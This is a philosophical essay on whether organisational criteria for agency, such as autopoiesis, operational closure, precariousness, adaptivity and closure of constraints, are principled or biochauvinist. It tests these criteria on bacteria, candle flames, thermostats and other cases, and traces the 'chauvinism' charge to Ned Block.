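# Biochauvinism and anthropocentric rationalism: are organisational criteria for agency principled?

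## What an account of agency has to decide

Agency is the capacity to act, so an agent is a system that does things rather than one to which things merely happen. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists disagree about what more a system needs to count as an agent. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists hold that an agent must produce and maintain itself, as a living cell does. They define this requirement in terms of organisation, meaning how the processes in a system depend on one another. Critics call this biochauvinism, the refusal to grant agency to a machine or an economy only because it is not biological, or not enough like an organism. Defenders reply that they require a kind of process, not a particular material. They in turn accuse their rivals of making human-like reasoning, belief and intention the test of all agency, a fault that could fairly be called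 anthropocentric rationalism.

### Doing and happening

A rat presses a lever with its paw to get food. A scientist then takes hold of the same paw and pushes it down on the lever. The paw may follow the same path both times, but the rat does something only in the first case. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) sets out Fred Dretske's account of such cases. On this account, a movement is part of an animal's behaviour when a salient part of its cause is inside the animal, and merely happens to the animal when the salient causes are outside. The same contrast applies to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* observes that if a person's head moves, she may or may not have moved it.

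Dretske's test is a good start, but it is too broad. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the example of Parkinson's tremors, which come from within the person's own body but which nobody regards as actions. The inner contribution is also hard to specify. Gravity and air resistance dominate the fall of both someone who dives off a cliff into the sea and someone who slips, but only the diver acts. Measuring energy spent or statistical influence during the fall would probably miss the difference, which lies in a few muscle movements at the cliff's edge.

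The origin of the inner cause is a further complication. Dretske separates what triggers a movement from what explains why the system has the structure it has. Suppose a thermostat controls a garage door. When the day grows warm, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, and this triggers the motor that opens the door. The strip controls the door rather than the furnace because someone wired it that way for their own reasons, such as cooling the house. In a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light goes on, the link between the light and the paw movement developed through the rat's own history of rewards. An account of agency therefore has to decide whether an inner cause is enough, or whether the system must also be, in some sense, the source of the goals that its inner workings serve.

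### Three families of account

Rationalists hold that an agent acts on beliefs, desires or reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard version to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action through intention. For example, someone walks to the kitchen because she wants a drink and believes there is one in the fridge. Things people do unintentionally count as actions because of their tie to something intentional. If a man turns on a light and so alerts a burglar he knew nothing about, alerting the burglar is also his action. On Davidson's causal theory, the beliefs and desires must also cause the movement in the right way. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but loosening his grip was not an action. The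 theory does not mention living matter, since what counts is the causal role of the mental states, although Davidson himself thought that only creatures with language have beliefs. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the rationalist picture also informed the work of AI researchers in the late 1990s who wanted to build systems that reason about goals and actions.

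Behavioural or interpretive accounts identify agents from the outside, as whatever we can usefully describe as pursuing goals. The best known is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat an object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, illustrates the advantage with a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from a tower. Newton's laws suffice to predict the cannonball's path, but to predict even roughly what the pigeon will do, we have to assume that it has the goal of not hitting the ground.

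Such descriptions are too easy to apply. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, note that an observer can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or a broken thermostat, stuck on one output, with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. They conclude that a system's agency can only be measured relative to a frame, a set of prior choices about where to draw the system's boundary, which causal variables to consider, which goals to treat as meaningful and which changes in behaviour to count as adaptation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise treats the stance as optional and allows many interpretations of the same system. Other accounts in this family propose a stricter rule. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* considers an animal that looks for food in many different ways and in response to many stimuli. No single chemical mechanism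 covers exactly those episodes, so the description "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" shows something they have in common that a physiological description would miss.

Organisational accounts, finally, make an agent a self-maintaining system that regulates its interactions with its environment. Barandiaran and his co-authors give the example of a bacterium that moves towards nutrients and away from poisons. It must keep exchanging matter and energy with its environment to survive, and some exchanges sustain it while others destroy it. Conditions can therefore be good or bad for the bacterium itself, whatever an observer thinks of them. More precisely, the view rests on closure (the system's processes depend on one another in a network) and precariousness (they would run down without that network). More recently, Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous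 Agency* that in agents, actions replace events, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

Readers disagree about how much biology this family of accounts requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Defining Agency* requires metabolic self-maintenance, so artificial systems lack even minimal agency. But the paper itself states that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that the processes involved could be neural patterns or social habits as well as chemical reactions.

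The interpretive and organisational families disagree most sharply over who settles an agent's boundaries and goals. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer must supply them, by going through a list of conditions taken largely from *Defining Agency*. Barandiaran and colleagues had already argued against observer-supplied boundaries. If every agent needs an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, then the observer, being an agent, needs a second observer, and so on without end. This argument shows only that some agents must have their identity without outside help. A robot might get its boundary from its designer and still be an agent, unless there is a separate reason to think otherwise.

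Accounts also differ on whether agency is all or nothing. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, treat it as a matter of degree that increases with the number and depth of the nested structures directing a system from inside. On a view like theirs, a thermostat may have a slight degree of agency.

### Four concepts of agency in biology

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts that people draw on when they call organisms agents. Under the minimal concept, an agent is anything that behaves, with Dretske's condition that the immediate cause of the behaviour be internal. Cells divide, hearts beat and mitochondria make ATP, which carries energy in cells, so they are all minimal agents, as are many machines. Okasha leaves out species.

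The concept of an intelligent agent comes from AI, where it applies to anything that senses its environment and flexibly changes its behaviour in response. The simplest kind, a reflex agent, follows rules that link each stimulus to a response, while more complex agents learn from experience, pursue a goal or search through possible plans. Almost every organism qualifies as an intelligent agent, and so do the cells inside an organism and the vertebrate immune system.

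Economists instead call an agent rational if its choices maximise its utility, and they intend no claim about its psychology. Suppose an animal chooses among a finite number of options, ranks any two of them, and ranks them transitively, so that if it ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, it ranks *a* above *c*. Then there is a function *u* that gives each option a number, such that *u(a)* > *u(b)* exactly when the animal prefers *a* to *b*. The animal behaves as if it were maximising *u*. Researchers have checked whether the choices of rats, pigeons and even insects meet such conditions.

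The intentional agent is the most demanding of the four, and the one rationalists have in mind. Its behaviour must come from its beliefs, desires and intentions. It has long been disputed whether any animals besides humans qualify. A bacterium that swims towards oxygen does not do so because it believes the oxygen lies ahead, and Okasha expects all parties to accept this.

Much of the disagreement about agency is between people who have different concepts in mind. A thermostat is an intelligent agent in the AI sense but, on most views, not an intentional agent, and these claims are compatible. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets aside the broad senses in which thermostats and cells are agents and focuses on systems that deliberate using a model of the world. A biologist who calls a bacterium an agent because it regulates its own exchanges need not disagree with that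 paper. The dispute becomes substantive when one side claims that its concept captures "genuine" agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* describes model-based deliberation as a hallmark of "genuine" agency, while *Defining Agency* uses the same adjective for systems that meet quite different conditions, so they cannot both be right about what genuine agency requires.

Okasha also separates two reasons for using the idea of agency in biology. Some people find it useful to treat organisms as if they were agents. A zoologist may explain why a female rat kills a malformed pup by writing that she "knows" it will not survive, which is a short way to give an evolutionary explanation without claiming anything about what the rat thinks. The economic or the intentional concept is adequate for that purpose. Others hold that organisms really are agents, and that this sets them apart from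 organs, ecosystems and species. The AI concept comes closest to what they need, but it also covers cells and organelles, so it cannot distinguish organisms on its own. Okasha thinks the problem is that all four concepts leave out autonomy.

Organisational accounts try to supply this, but a theorist's reasons for adopting them matter. If someone chooses criteria because they pick out organisms, a machine's failure to meet them is unsurprising and tells us little about whether the machine does things.

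### Neighbouring notions and test cases

Agency is distinct from consciousness. Ball reports that biologists now rarely make it depend on conscious intention, and *Biological agency*, a sceptical assessment of the idea, defines it as a capacity of all organisms, with or without a nervous system. Intelligence concerns how well a system solves problems, not whether it pursues anything, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats limiting an AI system's intelligence and removing its goals as different safety measures. Moral responsibility requires more than agency, since a cat acts when it pounces but nobody holds it to account. The two are easy to confuse because, as O'Brien remarks in *Intentional agency*, the intentional agents we consider are usually persons or moral agents too.

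Seven cases bring out the differences between the accounts:

- A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient by altering the rotation of its flagella, the filaments that propel it.
- A candle flame, whose heat melts and vaporises the wax that it burns.
- A thermostat, in which a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches the heating on or off.
- A honeybee colony, whose thousands of members feed from a common store, keep the brood warm and choose new nest sites together.
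- A species, a lineage of organisms that can last for millions of years, split in two or die out.
- An economy, in which households and firms trade goods and labour and adjust to one another's prices.
- A language-model agent, a program in which a model trained on text chooses and carries out steps, such as running code or searching the web, towards a task that a user sets.

Self-maintenance and regulation can occur separately. A flame maintains the conditions for its own burning but has no separate mechanism that corrects its course, while a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room but does nothing to keep itself in existence. Many other things, like the flame, sustain an ordered structure while they dissipate energy, including the convection patterns in the ocean and the atmosphere that Ball mentions.

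### When is a restriction principled?

Any account of agency that excludes rocks has to draw a line somewhere, so restricting agency is not a fault in itself. The question is what would make a restriction principled rather than prejudiced. Barandiaran and colleagues raise a version of this question about their own conditions, asking whether they are "an ad-hoc list constructed so as to fit our intuitions". They reply that the conditions support one another and all arise from a single kind of organisation.

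That reply addresses the suspicion that the list is a jumble, but it does less to address the suspicion of bias. They argue from the common usage of words such as "action", and people presumably formed that usage around animals and one another, long before machines could hold a conversation. A criterion might be unified and match ordinary usage closely, yet still exclude a machine only because it is unfamiliar. The same worry applies to rationalists, whose examples are nearly all adult humans. A principled restriction would need a reason why a system that lacks the favoured feature cannot act at all, and its proponents would have to apply that reason as strictly to flames and bee colonies as to computers.

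## The organisational criteria stated exactly

The organisational criteria for agency grew out of a definition of life that two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, proposed in the early 1970s. Later theorists added conditions because the definition did not explain why living things act to stay alive. Two versions now dominate. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Xabier Barandiaran and their colleagues describe networks of processes that sustain one another, while Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno describe sets of constraints that do so. Both versions count a bacterium as an agent and exclude candle flames and thermostats, but they exclude the flame at different points.

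### Autopoiesis and what it leaves out

Maturana and Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, to name what they took to be the defining property of life. Di Paolo (2008), in *Extended Life*, explains it as physical self-production together with self-distinction. A cell makes the molecules it consists of, including those of the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and this membrane holds together the molecules that produce it. The definition concerns the relations among the components, so a cell can replace all its molecules and still be the same cell as long as those relations hold.

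Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a system either produces itself or does not, and it disintegrates when it stops. Di Paolo argues that this makes the concept too weak to explain significance in the way Varela later wanted. Varela's favourite example was a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. He held that sugar has significance for the bacterium because it is good for the bacterium's autopoiesis, and more sugar seems to be better than less. But a bacterium in a thin sugar solution is as autopoietic as one in a rich solution, so by the definition it is doing no worse. Varela accounted for such differences by speaking of major and minor "breakdowns" in autopoiesis, but Di Paolo objects that something without degrees cannot partly break down.

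The definition also does not imply that an autopoietic system will act to preserve itself. It fits a system that has no means of compensating for disturbances and lasts only because, by luck, nothing disturbs it. The system's organisation also differs from an ordinary homeostatic variable, although people often describe it as the variable that the system keeps steady. Blood temperature can drift out of bounds and come back, but an organism that loses its organisation is dead.

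Di Paolo keeps the strict definition of autopoiesis and adds a separate property, adaptivity, which comes in degrees and can malfunction. He rejects the obvious repair of letting autopoiesis itself come in degrees, for two reasons. It would bring back the old checklists of the signs of life, such as growth, reproduction and responsiveness, which the theory was supposed to replace. It would also tie meaning too closely to metabolism, even though many things matter to an animal without directly affecting its chemistry.

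### Closure, precariousness and adaptivity

Di Paolo also generalises self-production beyond chemistry. Here *p* → *q* means that process *p* is a condition for process *q*. A set of processes *S* has operational closure if, for every process *p* in *S*, *q* → *p* for some process *q* in *S* and *p* → *r* for some process *r* in *S*. Every process in the network therefore depends on another member, and another member depends on it. Outside processes can still affect the network. Sunlight warming a pond affects the bacteria in it but does not depend on them, so it is not part of any bacterium's network. When a bacterium's waste gas drifts away, that process depends on the bacterium's processes, but it is not part of the network either if none of them depends on it.

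As stated, this condition is weaker than the idea behind it. Two bacteria in separate dishes together satisfy it, because each process in either dish has the required partners in its own dish. So do a patch of grass and an animal that eats the grass and gives nothing back. Di Paolo clearly intends something stronger, since he writes that the network closes on itself and defines a unity. A natural fix is to require that every process in the set depend, directly or through intermediaries, on every other. The two bacteria then form two networks, and so do the grass and the animal. This matters for agency because the theory has to count networks in order to count agents.

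Closure alone is also too easy to achieve, so Di Paolo adds a further condition, precariousness. A process is precarious if, in an otherwise equivalent physical situation, it would run down or stop without the network it belongs to. He illustrates the need for this condition with Bittorio, a computer model of a ring of cells whose states change according to fixed rules. Some patterns of activity in such a model sustain themselves and, on a suitable interpretation, are operationally closed. But the rules don't depend on the pattern and would go on operating if it vanished. In a living cell, by contrast, the reactions would stop if the cell fell apart. Di Paolo calls a system autonomous if it is both operationally closed and precarious. He also thinks that precariousness puts his account at odds with functionalism, but that is a separate claim and needs its own argument.

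To define adaptivity, he starts from a system's viability set, the range of states in which it survives. We can often estimate part of this range, for example the blood temperatures that a mammal can tolerate. A system is robust if it can undergo some disturbance without leaving the range. Adaptivity asks for more. When an adaptive system gets close enough to a limit of its viability, it can, in at least some circumstances:

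- distinguish tendencies that lead towards the limit from tendencies that lead away from it, and act on them accordingly;
- change a tendency that leads towards the limit into one that does not, or at least bring it closer to one that does not.

Suppose that *d* is the difference between an animal's blood temperature and the temperature that would kill it. If *d* is small and shrinking, an adaptive animal does something, such as shivering or moving into the sun, that stops *d* from shrinking before it reaches zero. A breakdown in Varela's sense can then be defined as a tendency towards the limit, which is more severe the less time it leaves and the more effort the system needs to counter it.

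The definition is deliberately broad. A system may adapt to only a few threats, and it may foresee harm or respond only once harm has begun. Di Paolo adds that, in practice, observers must be able to agree on how to measure distance from the limits and over what timescale to watch. This partly supports Abel and colleagues, who hold that agency is relative to an observer's choices. The limits themselves do not depend on the observer, since a bacterium dies at a certain temperature whoever is measuring. But how near is "sufficiently close" does seem to be a choice, and a borderline system could pass or fail because of it.

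### From adaptivity to agency

Di Paolo distinguishes behaviour from purely internal self-repair, which is adaptive but does nothing in the environment. Every living thing and its surroundings affect each other, a mutual influence that Maturana and Varela call structural coupling. This relation is symmetrical, and it also holds between a rock and a river. It becomes asymmetrical, and counts as behaviour, when adaptive mechanisms work across the system's boundary to regulate the coupling. This adds a second loop, in which the organism adjusts the mutual influence according to where it stands relative to its own limits.

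Barandiaran and colleagues turn this into three conditions, which a system must meet to be an agent:

- **Individuality.** The system must distinguish itself from its environment, which it does by being a precarious, operationally closed network.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** It must be an active source of its interactions with the environment, by regulating the coupling between them.
- **Normativity.** It must regulate those interactions in relation to norms, which it can succeed or fail in meeting.

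An agent is an autonomous organisation that helps to keep itself in existence by adaptively regulating its exchanges with its environment.

An individual's boundary need not be a skin or a membrane. The water boatman, an aquatic insect, uses tiny hairs on its abdomen to trap an air bubble, which it breathes from underwater. As the insect uses up oxygen, more diffuses into the bubble from the water. Di Paolo suggests that the bubble's mediation is so closely tied to the insect's vital functions that we might call the living system itself extended.

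Interactional asymmetry distinguishes a person who dives off a cliff from one who slips, because only the diver changed her relation to gravity, by pushing off. Normativity rules out the tremor of Parkinson's disease, because the person does not regulate it towards any end. Norms also differ from physical laws in that they can be violated, as when a bacterium swims the wrong way, whereas a planet cannot depart from the law of gravitation.

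None of these conditions refers to carbon, cells or genes. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that even a protocell, a cell-like chemical system much simpler than a bacterium, can be a genuine agent.

### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015) set out the other main version, as did Moreno and Mossio (2015) in a book. It begins by distinguishing processes from constraints, a distinction that *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (Cuciniello, 2026) explains in detail. A process is a physical or chemical change that produces, maintains or destroys something. A constraint influences a process without being altered by it over the relevant period. Enzymes are the standard example, as Corti (2022) notes in *The ‘Is’ and the ‘Ought’ of the Animal Organism*. An enzyme enables a reaction without being used up. The sugar that the reaction breaks down is not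 a constraint, because it is used up.

The definition has four parts:

- **Constraint.** *C* is a constraint on process *P* at timescale *τ* if *P* goes differently with *C* than it would without it, and *P* leaves *C* unaltered over *τ*.
- **Timescale.** The same thing can be a constraint over a short period and the product of a process over a longer one. An enzyme stays the same during the fraction of a second in which it catalyses a reaction, but over hours it degrades and the cell has to make more.
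- **Dependence.** *C₂* depends on *C₁* if *C₁* constrains a process that produces or maintains *C₂*.
- **Closure.** A set of constraints is closed if every member *C₁* depends on at least one other member *C₂*, and at least one other member *C₃* depends on *C₁*.

A much simplified cell with three constraints shows how this works. Ribosomes assemble amino acids into proteins, including enzymes. The enzymes catalyse reactions that turn food into other molecules, including the fats that make up the membrane. The membrane keeps the contents of the cell concentrated enough for it to build new ribosomes. Each of the three constrains a fast process while remaining intact itself, but lasts in the long run only because another member of the set constrains the process that renews it. If we dissolve the membrane, the contents disperse, the cell makes no new ribosomes, and before long it makes no new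 enzymes either. A test tube that holds the cell also constrains what happens in the cell, but it is not a member of the set, because nothing in the cell maintains the glass.

Matter and energy constantly flow through a system that is closed in this sense, which Cuciniello describes as thermodynamically open and organisationally closed. Not every cycle is a closed set of constraints. In the water cycle, vapour, rain and rivers are mostly stages that the water passes through, and they do not build one another the way enzymes and membranes do.

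The circle may look paradoxical. Kant called an organism both cause and effect of itself, and the philosopher Thomas Teufel argues that no mechanism could fit this description. If the whole that acts as cause is the same as the whole that results, something causes its own cause, and if they differ, there is only an ordinary series of causes without self-production. Cuciniello replies that the whole which stays the same is the set of relations among the constraints, while the matter changes. The heart pumps the blood that keeps the lungs alive, and the lungs take in the oxygen that keeps the heart alive. Each already exists when it acts and contributes to the other's later upkeep, so no effect comes before its cause. Saying that the whole maintains its parts is then shorthand for saying that the parts maintain one another.

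Moreno and Mossio, and more recently Virenque and Mossio, apply the theory to agency. On their account, a system is an agent if its closed organisation makes its interactions with the environment possible and those interactions help to maintain that organisation. A rabbit's foraging and a plant's bending towards the light both qualify, because the organism's parts produce the movement and the movement helps to maintain those parts.

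This account distinguishes a minimal agent from an adaptive one. A minimal agent interacts with its surroundings in ways that sustain it, but it can survive only in stable conditions. An adaptive agent can also change how it interacts when conditions change. The account holds that only adaptive agents are autonomous and that all actual organisms are adaptive. Barandiaran and colleagues require adaptive regulation for agency itself. The two accounts will agree about every known organism, but they could disagree about a protocell that takes in food but cannot respond when the food runs short.

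### Other kinds of closure

*Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of these ideas through logic, cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) and theoretical biology. It finds that theorists often mean different things by "closure".

| Version | Proposed by | What closes |
|---|---|---|
| Closure to information | W. Ross Ashby | Information and control, while energy still flows in |
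| Operational closure | Maturana and Varela | The operations or processes that make up the system |
| Closure to efficient causation | Robert Rosen | The things that do the making, all of which the system makes |
| Semantic closure | Howard Pattee | Symbolic rules in DNA and the physical processes that carry them out |
| Catalytic closure | Stuart Kauffman | Catalysed reactions among molecules |
| Closure of constraints | Montévil and Mossio | Constraints that maintain one another |

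These versions differ in strength. Rosen began with a regress. If a catalyst turns one chemical into another, something must make the catalyst, something else must make that, and so on. An organism stops the regress by making all of its own makers. Kauffman's version, catalytic closure, requires only that every molecule in a set either comes from outside as food or results from a reaction that some member of the set catalyses. Rubin and colleagues hold that this falls short of organisational closure, because the catalysts don't come from a fully closed network of makers. A mixture of chemicals might have catalytic closure without being anything like an agent.

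They also distinguish closure from feedback and from self-organisation. Early cyberneticists treated circular causation in living things as a feedback loop, in which a signal about the result of an action returns and corrects the next one. Such a loop need not build any of its own components. A self-organised system such as a convection current lasts only as long as something outside keeps one side hotter than the other, whereas a closed system re-establishes the constraints that allow it to continue. A bacterium also depends on an outside supply of food, but it uses that supply to rebuild the structures that channel it.

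Rubin and colleagues go further and argue that no algorithm can fully capture organisational closure. They class the versions by Ashby and Kauffman as computable, and those by Rosen and by Maturana and Varela as non-computable. This is contested, since Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published what they called a computable expression of Rosen's closure in 2009. Rubin and colleagues object that it misrepresents Rosen's scheme and allows computations that never finish, though they describe their conclusions as provisional. The definitions of operational closure and closure of constraints given above do not depend on whether closure is computable. The argument that a computer lacks closure because closure is not computable is therefore different from the argument that a computer does not maintain its own parts.

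### A bacterium, a flame and a thermostat

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* meets all of the conditions. Its ribosomes, enzymes, membrane and thousands of other components form a closed set. It is precarious, since its proteins degrade and its reactions would stop if the cell burst. It is also adaptive. When glucose runs low and lactose is available, two proteins that act on the *lac* operon, a stretch of DNA, switch on the production of what the cell needs to use lactose. Cuciniello uses this case to show that the same events can be explained both by how the proteins work and by the fact that they keep the cell viable when its food changes.

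Switching on the *lac* operon mostly alters the cell's internal workings, although one of the proteins it produces brings lactose in through the membrane. Swimming is a clearer case of interactional asymmetry. *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that randomly change its direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so on average it drifts up the gradient. The water and the sugar affect the cell throughout, but the cell controls how its movement depends on them. Swimming also meets the normativity condition, because it tends to bring the cell to the food that sustains it and can fail to do so. For example, *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use, because its receptors respond to a sign of food rather than to whether the cell benefits. This complication matters for the question of where the cell's norms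 come from.

A candle flame seems to meet a surprising amount of Di Paolo's version of the criteria. Its heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick, vaporises and burns, producing more heat. Each process depends on another in the loop and is a condition for the next. Each would also stop if the loop were broken, so the network looks precarious as well as closed. But the flame is not adaptive. Its straightening after a draught drops is only robustness, because nothing in the flame distinguishes a draught that is about to put it out from a harmless one and changes its behaviour in response. It therefore also fails interactional asymmetry and normativity.

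On the constraint version, the flame fails earlier. Corti reports that Mossio and his colleagues require a self-maintaining system to have "organisational differentiation", meaning distinct structures, some of which the system generates. The wick constrains the burning, but the flame did not make the wick and slowly destroys it. The flame does perhaps produce one constraint, the rising current of hot air that draws in fresh oxygen. But a single constraint cannot form a closed set, because each member of such a set must depend on another member. The flame is not an agent on either version, but it lacks the relevant kind of organisation only on the constraint version.

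The thermostat has the opposite weakness. It regulates temperature through a loop in which the room's temperature bends the strip, the strip switches the heating, and the heating changes the room's temperature. A generous reader could call this operationally closed, but it is not precarious, because the strip goes on bending with the temperature if we disconnect the heating. In terms of constraints, the strip and the switch control the flow of current, but neither produces nor repairs the other. The thermostat therefore fails individuality, and with it normativity. A room at 15 degrees instead of 20 may be bad for the people in it, but it does not affect whether the thermostat continues to exist.

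This verdict is harder to defend if the heating also protects the thermostat. Some heating systems switch themselves on in freezing weather to stop their pipes from bursting. Suppose the same cold would also crack the thermostat. The thermostat would then protect the pipes by switching on the heating, and the pipes would protect the thermostat by carrying the heat. Each would help to maintain the other, which seems to be what closure requires. A defender can reply that protecting a part from frost is not enough. Cuciniello calls the dependences between constraints "generative", meaning that one constraint produces another, and no part of the heating system makes or rebuilds any other part. That reply seems intuitively right, but it requires "maintain" in the definition of closure to mean something close to "produce", and theorists must apply that meaning as strictly to groups of organisms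 as to organisms.

### How a norm is supposed to arise

Organisational accounts lose their main advantage over interpretive ones if an observer has to decide what counts as success for a system, so their proponents try to derive norms from self-maintenance. Corti explains the reasoning using the parts of an organism. A closed system lasts only as long as its parts make certain contributions. If the heart stops pumping, the body dies, and the heart dies with it. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and what the heart ought to do. Mossio and the philosopher Leonardo Bich write that "the system must behave in a specific way, otherwise it would cease to exist".

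The step from "would cease to exist" to "ought" is not obviously valid. A flame goes out without oxygen, but few people would conclude that the air ought to supply it. Defenders can point out that a heart differs from the oxygen around a flame because its pumping helps to sustain the body that maintains it, and so is part of the reason the heart still exists. This difference is real, and it explains why they count only constraints within a closed set as having functions. Cuciniello nevertheless describes this account of normativity as still contentious.

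A norm for a part is not yet a norm for an agent. A heart ought to pump, but it does not follow that the heart acts. Di Paolo's account addresses the system as a whole. He argues that a norm belongs to an animal only if the animal itself distinguishes conditions that threaten its viability from those that do not, and regulates what it does accordingly. Our own judgement that a sick animal is worse off than a healthy one, or that a dangerous place is worse than a safe one, is not enough. Closure and precariousness ensure that some conditions sustain the bacterium and others destroy it. Adaptivity ensures that the bacterium adjusts what it does to that difference, and only then is sugar good *for* the bacterium in a sense that bears on its behaviour.

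This conclusion gives a standard by which the bacterium can succeed or fail, but it does not show that the bacterium's survival is good in itself or that anyone has a reason to help it survive.

Corti also reviews three difficulties about which things the derivation covers:

- **Dispensable parts.** A person can live without working eyes or ears, yet these surely have functions. The defenders distinguish primary functions, which the system needs in order to exist at all, from secondary functions, which belong to more complex forms of organisation. Critics answer that a deaf person's body goes on maintaining ears that contribute nothing to it.
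- **Reproduction.** Sperm do nothing to maintain the animal that produces them. The defenders enlarge the system to include both parent and offspring, linked by a chain of dependences across generations.
- **Malfunction.** If a part's function is what it actually contributes, a part that stops contributing has no function, and so cannot be malfunctioning. The defenders reply that an adaptive system can work in several ways, so each part has a range within which it can operate. A part malfunctions if it works outside its range and so hinders adaptation.

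The difficulty about reproduction applies to actions as well. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die. A salmon is still an agent on Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because it spent years finding food and escaping predators, but its own survival cannot be the norm of its last journey. If we enlarge the system to include its offspring, the norm belongs to something larger than the swimming fish. Di Paolo loosens the tie to survival differently. He denies that all norms refer back to metabolism, and allows that other self-sustaining patterns can arise in an animal's life and bring their own norms. That may help with habits and skills, but it is less clear what pattern in the individual salmon the final journey would sustain.

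### How much purpose does this give?

Even if the derivation works, it may yield only a limited notion of purpose. Virenque and Mossio, whom Cuciniello quotes, write that "the purpose of living beings is their own organization". Cuciniello argues that closure of constraints gives a natural, mechanistic account of purpose, but treats purpose as little more than staying the same. She calls this the minimal model. It includes regulation only as a means of stability, as when someone loses a kidney and the other grows to do the work of both. The model suits physiology, the study of how an existing body keeps itself going.

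Development is much harder to explain by self-maintenance. A caterpillar that becomes a moth dismantles much of the organisation it had been maintaining, so it has failed if its purpose was to keep that organisation. Its purpose could instead have been to become a moth, but self-maintenance in the present does not explain a purpose that lies in a future state. The philosophers Laura Nuño de la Rosa and Tiago Rama both raise versions of this objection. Nuño de la Rosa adds that an early vertebrate embryo lacks the integration it needs to maintain itself as a whole, so it has to develop before it can do so.

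Bich and the philosopher Derek Skillings reply with a richer model, in which regulation can also change an organism's goals. In their view, development has no intermediate stages. A tadpole maintains itself as a tadpole, not as an unfinished frog, and its regulatory mechanisms govern the passage from one self-maintaining organisation to the next. Bich and Skillings hold that development starts only once an embryo's cells have formed a single integrated organism, so the early cell divisions are not part of it. The tadpole is connected to the frog by organisational continuity, which means that each organisation causally depends on the one before it and closure is present throughout.

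This allows purposes to change, but Cuciniello thinks it reopens a problem that the minimal model had solved. In the minimal model, the circle of dependences determines the goal. Regulatory mechanisms can control that circle because they are partly independent of it, so their goals must come from somewhere else. Proponents sometimes answer that the mechanisms evolved, but in that case natural selection set the goals and the organism only carries them out. *E. coli*, for example, is attracted to chemicals it cannot use because its receptors track what tended to accompany food in its ancestors' environment. Cuciniello suggests, without claiming to have worked the idea out, that organisms help to shape their own evolution, so a lineage might count as a larger organised system that sets its own goals over time. This would move the source of the norms away from the individual organism.

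An organism may not need to have originated its goals to be an agent. People do not choose to feel hunger, but they are still acting when they look for food. If that is right, an outside origin cannot be what disqualifies the thermostat's set temperature either. The difference has to lie in what pursuing the goal now does for the system. A bacterium that follows its inherited norms usually stays alive and so can keep rebuilding its receptors and flagella, whereas a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees does nothing to rebuild its bimetallic strip.

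## The charge of biochauvinism

A critic can accept that a bacterium rebuilds its own parts and a thermostat does not, and still ask why this difference should determine which of them is an agent. If the only answer is that living things resemble the bacterium, the critic will call the criterion biochauvinist. Philosophers have used "biochauvinism" and the older word "chauvinism" in several senses, to make at least four different arguments.

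### Where the word comes from

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block named two opposite mistakes a theory of mind can make. A theory is chauvinist if it denies mental states to systems that have them, and liberal if it attributes mental states to systems that lack them. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, had already accused their opponents of the first mistake. If pain is a certain state of the brain, a creature without a brain cannot feel pain, even if injury puts it into a state that makes it worry and cry out. Functionalism allows that such a creature can feel pain. For this reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, philosophers have seen functionalism as the less "(species-) chauvinistic" theory.

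Block argues that functionalists cannot avoid both mistakes either. He imagines a body that looks human but has a hollow head full of little men. Each man follows one simple rule, such as "if the card on the wall reads G and a certain light comes on, press a certain button and change the card to M." Together they reproduce the pattern of causes and effects in your mind, so a functionalist seems forced to say that the whole system has your mental states, which Block considers far too liberal.

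Functionalists could respond by requiring a closer match to human psychology, but then they exclude too much. Suppose we meet Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and read our scientific journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian brains work very differently from ours, perhaps storing a great deal and computing little where ours do the reverse. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that Martians do not think or enjoy anything.

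The same problem arises for a system's inputs and outputs. If we describe outputs as movements of arms and legs, we exclude intelligent creatures shaped like snakes, or ones that communicate through magnetic fields. If we say only that there must be some inputs and outputs, we include almost anything, perhaps even a national economy. Block presents this as a challenge to functionalists to find a description that avoids both mistakes, not as a refutation of functionalism.

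To show that a theory is chauvinist in Block's sense, we must already know that the system it excludes has a mind. Block describes the Martians so that hardly anyone will doubt they have one. But the two sides dispute whether a simple robot acts, so a critic cannot establish the charge just by pointing out that a criterion excludes the robot.

Di Paolo, an organisational theorist, brought the prefix "bio" into the debate about organisation while discussing Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind hypothesis, which holds that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind. He praised the spirit of the hypothesis as "non-bio-chauvinist" and claimed the same for his own definition of cognition, adding that extended-mind theorists were still chauvinist about human abilities. His definition covers any system that regulates its interactions according to what is good or bad for it,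 whatever its species.

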